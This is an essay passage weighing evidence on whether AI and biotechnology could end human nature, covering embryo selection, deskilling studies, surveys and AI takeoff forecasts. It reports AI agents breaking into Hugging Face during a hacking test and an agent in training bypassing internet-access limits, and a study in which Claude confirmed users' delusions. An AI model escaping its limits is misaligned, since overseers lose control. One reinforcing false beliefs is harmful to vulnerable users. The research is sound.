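Revenue shows whether customers find AI useful, but its growth can also appear to accelerate when individual companies are growing at steady rates. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises.

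Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and multiplies it by ten every year. Their combined revenue rises from 10 to 37, then 181, then 1,243. It grows 3.7-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.9-fold, even though each company's growth rate stays the same. The total's yearly growth would level off at tenfold unless the faster company's growth rate rose.

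The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a record time horizon won't by itself persuade companies to hand work over to AI. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that AI has stopped improving, and rising sales are weak evidence that AI is improving itself.

### The pauses of 2026

Several developers slowed or stopped some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI then paused other training and testing in which its most capable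 models used tools. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, as Reuters reported that month. Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

So people noticed trouble and acted within weeks, which counts against the idea that nobody would heed early warnings. But they were responding to break-ins and failures of control, not to AI changing human beings or taking over their decisions. Such limited responses are compatible with both the sudden and the gradual version.

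Amodei went further in September, when he called for a slower pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. He made it during METR's assessment, which still put Anthropic's pace in October at about twice the old rate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged the company's public report in August to have understated the acceleration, so people outside the company could have known of the danger and still underestimated the speed.

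## Evidence from changes already seen in people

If human nature is ending gradually, researchers should already be able to measure some change in people. They have measured several changes, but most are in behaviour, which has always varied. In *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, an interview with the podcast host Joseph Walker, Fukuyama distinguishes altering human nature from "just altering human behaviour".

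In the 1990s Fukuyama expected biotechnology to matter more than information technology, but the internet has since proved much more disruptive than he imagined. He still considers biotechnology more fundamental, because it could change what a human being is and so unsettle the basis of human rights. Inheritance matters most to him, because an edited gene affects all of a person's descendants, while a drug affects only the person who takes it.

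If every child took a drug that abolished grief, human nature would still be intact, because a child who went without the drug would grieve. Few people would find that reassuring if no child ever did go without it. But the distinction between suppressing a trait and changing human nature suggests a practical test, which is to take a technology away and see whether the old trait comes back.

### Edited and selected children

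Walker counts three births after heritable gene editing, all in China: the twins Lulu and Nana in 2018 and a girl called Amy in 2019. A Chinese court sent the scientist responsible, He Jiankui, to prison for three years. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. About one in a hundred people of northern European descent lack a working copy of that gene, so even complete success would have given the girls a trait that some people already have. Roughly a billion children have been born since 2018, so three edited births have no measurable effect on what is typical of the species.

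Fukuyama still thinks more will follow, because he considers it "such an obvious path for somebody with a lot of money and ambition". He thinks it unlikely that anyone will breed a class of slaves, as in *Brave New World*, and more likely that elites will begin to separate themselves genetically from everyone else. He points out that badly fed medieval peasants were shorter than aristocrats, which reinforced the belief that the classes deserved different political rights.

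Embryo selection is already available and needs no editing. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can have several embryos tested and choose the one with the best genetic score for some trait. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain in standard deviations is

gain = m√(s/2)

where s is the share of the variation among people that the score explains, and m is how far the best of several random draws from a normal distribution lies above the average. For five draws m is 1.16, and for ten it is 1.54. The formula halves s because the embryos of one couple vary only about half as much, in terms of variance, as unrelated people do.

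With five embryos and a score that explains 5 percent of the variation in intelligence test results, the gain is 0.18 standard deviations, or a little under three points. In 2019 the geneticists Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated a similar gain, about 2.5 points. Ten embryos and a score that explains 10 percent would give 0.34 standard deviations, or about five points. Adding more embryos helps little, since even a hundred would raise the gain only to 0.56 standard deviations.

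The smallest of these gains is close to the drift of 0.2 standard deviations per generation in the earlier example, where the old trait stopped being typical after ten generations. The technology for such a drift therefore exists, but a population's average moves only in proportion to the share of parents who use it. The table shows how long the average would take to move by two standard deviations, assuming 25-year generations.

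| Share of children born after selection | Five embryos, score explains 5% | Ten embryos, score explains 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10,900 years | 5,800 years |
| 10% | 2,700 years | 1,450 years |
| 100% | 270 years | 145 years |

About one birth in forty in the United States follows IVF, which corresponds to the first row, but most of those parents don't choose embryos for intelligence, so even the first row shows faster change than is happening now. That rate also depends on all parents selecting for the same trait and on the scores staying accurate for centuries. At present rates, embryo selection can't end human nature on any timescale that matters. It could do so within a few centuries if nearly everyone used it, and sooner if laboratories learned to breed several generations of embryos in a dish.

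### Implants and drugs

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, reported in September 2025 that twelve people with severe paralysis had received its implant. Electrodes pick up activity in the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns it into cursor movements, so the person can use a computer by thinking about moving. Other groups have turned attempted speech into text. In a 2023 experiment at Stanford, a woman who could no longer speak clearly produced 62 words a minute this way, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

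About a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into signals for the auditory nerve, and well over a hundred thousand have had electrodes implanted deep in the brain, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease. But nearly all of these devices bring people closer to the normal range of human ability, and children don't inherit them. Fukuyama expects a "gradual merger of computers and human brains", though he says he doesn't want to speculate too much about it. The implants so far are too few and too limited to show that such a merger has begun.

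Drugs reach far more people. In 2023 about one American adult in nine took prescription medicine for depression. Fukuyama predicted correctly in 2002 that drugs would spread before genetic engineering did. He still worries that they could make people compliant. He tells Walker that labour camps and propaganda failed to do this, but that better tools might succeed. He thinks our taste for risk evolved for good reasons, and that a society without it would stop innovating. Some patients say that antidepressants flatten their emotions. But most people who take them want relief from an illness, and nobody has shown that the drugs have made whole populations more obedient.

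### Whether people lose skills to AI

Researchers have tested for changes in behaviour by taking the technology away, most often by letting people work with AI and then measuring how they do without it. The best-known result comes from doctors who examine the bowel for growths. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using software to highlight possible polyps at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the software ran on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

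The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. They found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before.

The doctors may not have lost any skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study didn't record how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that such experienced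 doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. That fits an earlier study Zhou mentions, in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was marking polyps for them.

A Norwegian trial found no sign that doctors lost skill at colonoscopy after using AI, or that they learned anything lasting from it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent afterwards, though some of them did very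 few examinations in the last phase. Once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were about the same at the end as at the start.

The Norwegian trial differs from the Polish study, although Yuichi Mori worked on both. It used different software and counted polyps by size. Its less experienced doctors were also still learning, and their improvement could hide a loss of skill. More importantly, the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it. Doctors who expect to have the software again soon may look less carefully without it, and may recover once it is permanently removed. If so, the Polish result reflects reliance on a tool that is only sometimes available.

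Medicine offers little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites only the Polish study as direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, treats that study's result as reassuring.

In an experiment on the general public, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people twelve fraction problems and randomly assigned about half of them a chatbot. The chatbot already had the solutions, so people could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to try alone. People who had used the chatbot solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

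Part of the gap arose because the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak solvers with a chatbot could avoid being dropped by copying. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, they instead tested everyone beforehand. The gap in performance remained but shrank to about a third of its original size, at 71 percent against 77 percent. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, which made the evidence that people gave up more easily much weaker. Liu and colleagues report both effects again in a third experiment, on reading.

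How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had it. But the chatbot's users chose how to use it, so the groups may already have differed in motivation. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same weakness. People who asked AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86.

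In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant, and then asked them all to answer questions about it unaided. People who had used AI did no worse on these questions than the rest, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. Heavy AI users did well on the questions only if they had also put effort into the task themselves.

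These results may not contradict each other. Liu and colleagues tested people on new problems, where the practice they had skipped would have helped. Cruces and colleagues asked people about a problem they had just finished, where reading a good answer helps. Both tasks took people well under an hour. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes further experiments in which schoolchildren and programmers learned less with AI, and one that detected neither harm nor benefit afterwards. The paper warns that such results do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

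Even if longer studies found a lasting loss, it would be a change in behaviour. People who have practised fractions less are worse at them but can still learn them, and so can their children. A society would lose the skill permanently only if nobody could teach it or work it out again.

### Attachment and borrowed judgement

AI could also change what people believe, whom they love and who makes their decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations the public had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could give someone false beliefs, replace their values, or lead them to act against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, since a sailor who relies on GPS and has forgotten how to steer by the stars can still go where he wants.

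Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076 percent of conversations. Claude confirmed some users' belief that spies or relatives were plotting against them, and told others that they were prophets. In 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 720, a user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. In 0.018 percent, or about 270, a user had apparently acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written. The researchers found no case in which someone's values had clearly been replaced.

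About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower someone, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development. The totals may be too low, because a user who regretted following Claude's advice might never return to say so. But the classifier makes mistakes, and the study has no comparison group. Friends and fortune-tellers also confirm people's suspicions, so some of these users would probably have ended up with the same beliefs without AI.

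The problem seems to be growing. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a sample of over half a million conversations that users had chosen to rate. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. People may have become more willing to confide in AI, or the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. One year of such data isn't enough to forecast the coming decades.

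Some users were strongly attached to Claude. They called it a husband or girlfriend, kept anniversary dates and saved files to carry its personality over to the next conversation. Its most common role, though, was substitute therapist. Evidence on how such attachment affects people is mixed. In experiments published in 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. In a four-week trial with 981 people, also from 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues found that those who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

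Attachment to AI is poor evidence that human nature is disappearing. People have long loved pets, and Fukuyama tells Walker that people love dogs because dogs have obvious, very human-like emotions. Someone who falls in love with a chatbot is directing the usual human need for affection at a new object. Human nature would be at risk if people stopped needing affection. If such attachments became common enough to replace marriage and friendship, people would live very differently and might have fewer children, but they would still have the traits we have.

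Borrowed judgement, in which people hand decisions over to AI, is more relevant to displacement. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win because they are faster, but their decisions reflect human values less well, important work could serve people's wishes less well even while people still do part of it. That would be an early stage of gradual disempowerment. The conversations show only that some people hand over decisions in their private lives, which is a much smaller change than losing control of an economy.

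### Whether people notice and object

Users rated conversations with at least moderate potential to disempower them more favourably than the average conversation. Ratings were also above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their own values. Some users who had acted against their values wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition. So people often noticed that they had behaved unlike themselves, but rarely that they had come to believe something false. This is to be expected, because nobody can hold a belief while regarding it as false. If AI changes people without their noticing, it will more likely do so through their beliefs than their actions.

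People can also object to losing a technology. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. People had welcomed GPT-4o little more than a year earlier, and its introduction was already hard to reverse.

Scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment in heritable gene editing as soon as they heard of it. In a 2020 survey, 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. People objected most strongly to the technology that comes closest to altering human nature in Fukuyama's sense, and they did so after only three births. This counts against the idea that nobody would recognise such a change. Embryo selection has met less resistance, perhaps because each child is one the parents could have had anyway. It would therefore be the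 easier way to change people without alarming them.

Fukuyama gives longer life as an example of a change that nobody will resist. He thinks it would be a disaster for society if people routinely lived to very advanced ages, because new ideas often catch on only after a generation dies. But nobody wants to die, so he sees no political support for stopping life extension. Longer lives would leave most human traits in place, but they fit the pattern of a change that each person wants and that may harm society as a whole.

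In *Artificial Intelligence, Bioenhancement, and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess (2016) predicts a visible change that will come "in untidy increments and jumps" over many decades around the middle of this century. Each improvement would raise the standard of normal performance, so people would have to keep upgrading to meet it. He also expects people to form groups based on their enhancements, with new prejudices and conflicts between them. He expects some individuals to change so much that others no longer see them as clearly human.

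Bess calls this pace relatively sudden, because farming and metal tools spread over centuries and gave societies time to adapt, whereas this change would take a century at most. It would still be too slow for the sudden version as defined here, and it doesn't fully fit the gradual version either, because people fighting over enhancements would have noticed them. Ten years after he wrote, the incremental changes have been mostly in software and hardly at all in bodies, so no enhanced groups yet exist for anyone to envy or fear. Bess recommends postponing radical self-modification until society has had time to assess the consequences. The bans on heritable editing postpone one such technology, and Jedlička would expect more opposition of this kind as the stakes become clearer.

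### Comparison with writing and television

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful, because they would rely on marks outside themselves. He was probably right that literate people memorise less. Learning to read also changes the brain. In 2010 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues compared literate and illiterate adults and found that readers' brains responded differently to written words and to spoken language. Yet children of literate parents still have to learn to read from the beginning, so after some five thousand years writing has not become part of human nature in the inherited sense.

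Changes in behaviour can also be larger than anything gene technology has achieved. During much of the twentieth century, average intelligence test scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries. If every child were selected from five embryos, the same gain would take a whole generation. Genes can't have changed that fast, so the causes must lie in schooling, health and other parts of the environment. In Norway, scores later fell, even between brothers. A shift of this size in a typical trait is therefore not enough to show that human nature is changing.

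Unlike a book or a television programme, AI can respond to each person individually. A chatbot can respond to one person's suspicions for hours, or write the message that ends a particular relationship. Human letter-writers and advisers have always done such work for those who could find and afford them, but their clients usually had to wait for an appointment. The difference between AI and earlier media is greatest for displacement, because AI can take over decisions that those media could only influence. No one has yet measured a difference for alteration.

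Television also shows why such effects are hard to judge early. It reached American cities in different years, so the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2008) could compare children who had grown up with it to those who hadn't. They found that watching television before starting school did not lower test scores in adolescence, and may have raised them slightly. This comparison will be harder to make for AI, because chatbots became available in most of the world at almost the same time, and there may soon be few children who have grown up without them.

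## Evidence from forecasts and surveys

Vinge's prediction can be tested because he gave dates. In 1993 he answered the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising success for thirty years by saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005. As of October 2026, a little over four years of the window remain. Machines now outdo people at many mental tasks, but nobody has shown one that outdoes them in general. If none appears by the end of 2030, Vinge will have been wrong about the date. But he never said how surprised he would be, so a miss would not show how badly he had judged the odds.

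### How earlier dates have done

Several other forecasters predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating how many operations a brain performs each second and working out when a computer would match it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected supercomputers of human ability by 2010, but by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Since 1999 Kurzweil has predicted 2029. Since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

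It is too early to call this a good record, although *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, describes it as surprisingly good. Only Moravec's first date has passed, and it was wrong. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates look good mainly because many people now expect something similar, which only compares one forecast with another. People are also more likely to remember old forecasts that still look sensible.

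More recent forecasts of this type have tended to give earlier dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain. She gave a 50 percent chance that AI with at least as big an effect as the Industrial Revolution would arrive by 2050. Davidson's 2023 model gave 2040 for human-level AI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer figures his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

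### How fast a takeoff would be

Forecasts of when AI will match human experts give little indication of how quickly superintelligence would follow. Two people can agree on 2032 and still disagree about whether superintelligence will follow in 2033 or 2060. Only 2033 would fit the sudden version.

In 2023 Davidson estimated how long AI takeoff would last, defining it as the time from AI that can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100, he gave a 25 percent chance that takeoff would last less than a year. Even if progress was continuous, without a sudden jump, he gave about a 15 percent chance of takeoff in under a year and about 60 percent in under five years. He expected the further step to superintelligence to take less than a year, unless people chose to go slower.

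Davidson warned that his numbers were not robust. If he counted tasks in AI research instead of the whole economy, the chance of a takeoff in under a year fell from 25 to 10 percent. He expected AI to automate its own research early, so it would already be speeding up its own progress by the time it could do a fifth of the economy's tasks. If human-level AI needed only a hundred-thousandth of the computing power in his central estimate, the chance rose to 40 percent.

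The AI Futures Model, whose main forecasters are Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, divides the process into three stages. First, AI takes over all the coding at a leading AI company. The model estimates when this will happen by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. It allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI speeding up its own development, and for each doubling of the horizon becoming easier than the last. Second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Third, AI does all the research. Progress then either accelerates to superintelligence or stalls until the company gets more computing power.

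| Forecast | Takeoff starts when AI can do | Takeoff ends with | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | AI able to do all of them | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Davidson, 2023 | 20% of tasks in AI research | AI able to do all of them | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | All of a leading company's coding | Superintelligence | 30% | 60% | Not given |

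The AI Futures Model defines a superintelligence as an AI about twice as far ahead of the best people as the best people are ahead of the median professional. Chalmers's definition requires a much larger lead.

Much of Lifland's 60 percent also comes from judgement. The model gave him 26 percent for under a year and 43 percent for under three years. He raised both, partly because the model leaves out the ways AI could help design and make chips or speed up the rest of the economy.

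The model does not usually produce a self-sustaining loop. In its median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20 percent longer than the last. This matches the slowest row of the earlier table of doublings, where k is below 1. The doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the simulations. More computing power and better coding also help, so takeoff can be faster than research taste alone would make it.

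In the group's older model, built for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Only 17 percent of the new simulations are at least that fast. With Lifland's median settings, the new model also forecast the arrival of a superhuman programmer in December 2031 instead of January 2027. The older model contained a bug and did not properly account for ideas getting harder to find. According to AI Futures Project, such corrections changed its forecasters' views more than new evidence about AI did.

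The dates moved earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. The task horizons METR measures had grown faster than either expected. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the expected time between the two milestones hardly changed.

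In August, AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier once more but made very fast takeoffs less likely. The model now counts the time it takes to train a new system before anyone benefits from better software. It also has a second way to date automated coding, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI doubles their speed today, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a twentyfold speedup. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

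log₂(19/1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That points to about May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast today, which is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the wait would be 44 months. If the gain doubled every ten months instead of every five, the wait would be 42 months. An error in the doubling time can therefore matter as much as a very large error in the starting point.

A third method uses the revenue of AI companies, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this agreement as some reason for confidence. But the same forecasters chose the settings for every method, and they admit they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views. AI Futures Project also compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress had been roughly 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. This comparison is a better test because the group published the scenario in April 2025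 and could not adjust it afterwards.

These forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, but companies may not do so after the pauses of 2026. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo's August median for AI at the level of top experts is November 2028. If that is right, there would still be two years left in Vinge's window for something clearly superhuman to appear.

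A fast takeoff would be only the first step towards a sudden end of human nature. Multiplying Lifland's 60 percent by the earlier illustrative figure of 41 percent for the four further premises gives about 25 percent. This does not account for the time the later steps would take.

### What larger groups expect

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times about the argument for an intelligence explosion. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked them about a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, making technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Just under 30 percent of those who answered the question thought the argument was probably right, about a quarter gave it roughly even odds, and nearly half thought it was probably wrong. The answers had barely changed since 2016, even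 though AI had advanced greatly in between.

In the same survey, the answers depended heavily on wording. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for every occupation becoming fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second would take 69 years longer. AI Futures Project points out that answers also differed greatly depending on whether researchers were asked how likely the milestone was by a given year or in what year it would reach a given probability. It infers that most of them had not thought much about such forecasts.

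The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If they do, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives, someone who held exactly the experts' median views would give it only a 40 percent chance by 2050. The definition is demanding, since the AI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute says that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

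People closer to the technology often expect a shorter wait. In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a joint paper on AI that automates AI research. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), they say some tentative extrapolations point to AI completing, by the middle of 2028, research projects that take months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering, raises its author's estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30, but describes these guesses as unstable.

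The 2028 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. AI might automate most research projects long before it could replace a good lawyer or manager. Employees of AI companies also see unreleased systems, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously. But they have chosen careers that make most sense if AI will soon matter a great deal, and some would profit if investors believed this.

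### Surveys about people themselves

Forecasts of AI don't show whether people will change. The best-known survey on that question is *Being Human in 2035* (2025), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the center invited more than 2,000 engineers, executives, officials, academics and others to take part. Of these, 301 answered at least part of the survey, and about 250 to 260 answered each multiple-choice question.

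One question concerned "the amount of change in being human for digitally connected people" by 2035:

| Expected change | Experts, early 2025 | US adults, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental or revolutionary | 23% | 52% (with the row below) |
| Deep and meaningful | 38% | |
| Clear and distinct | 31% | 38% |
| Barely perceptible | 5% | 7% |
| None worth noticing | 3% | 3% |

Sixty-one percent of the experts expected at least deep change. Half thought AI would change people for better and worse about equally, 23 percent mostly for the worse and 16 percent mostly for the better. Pessimism was most common about deep thinking and social and emotional intelligence, where 50 percent expected more harm than good. Optimists outnumbered pessimists on only three of the twelve traits in the survey: curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

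The center calls the survey nonscientific because it did not choose its experts at random and let them pass the invitation on to others. Those who replied may also differ from those who didn't. Suppose half of the people invited expected deep change and were one and a half times as likely to reply as the others. Their replies would then make up 60 percent of the total, almost exactly the share in the survey.

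This is less of a problem in the public survey. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) put the same questions to 1,005 American adults from a panel built on random selection, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The 52 percent who expected deep or revolutionary change therefore represent about half of American adults. The public was more pessimistic than the experts about curiosity, decision-making and creativity, and less sure of its answers. People with more education were more likely to expect harm, although they usually view new technology more favorably than others do.

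Later surveys show similar worries. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *2026 U.S. Survey* (2026), nearly two-thirds of American adults said AI was likely to undermine people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking. Majorities in Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* saw AI as bad for creative thinking and for relationships. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) also surveyed experts again. It invited more than 4,000, and 82 percent of the 386 who responded said that AI would play a significantly larger role in people's lives and in society within ten years. That answer concerns displacement more than alteration, and it doesn't show that people would lose control.

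These results count somewhat against the idea that people won't notice what AI does to them, since many already expect to be worse off for it. But daily users in the 2026 survey said they were satisfied with how useful AI was to them. In another survey that year, 27 percent of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots. People can therefore worry about what a technology does to everyone and still welcome it in their own lives, which is how they would behave in the gradual version.

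We can learn much less about human nature from the questions. The first question in *Being Human in 2035* combines the essence of being human with how people act, what they value and how they see themselves. Someone who expects students to write fewer essays could honestly answer that AI will bring deep change, but by Fukuyama's distinction that would be a change in behaviour, not in human nature. The experts can hardly have meant a change in typical human genes, because more than four in five of the people who will be alive in 2035 had already been born when the survey was answered.

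Hardly any survey includes a direct question about whether human nature will end. Researchers could usefully name some traits, such as grief or attachment to one's children, and ask respondents how likely it is that most people in 2100 will lack them. They could then ask whether respondents would call that an end of human nature. A respondent who expected this loss but answered no to the second question would be predicting the change that the gradual version describes, without regarding it as an end.
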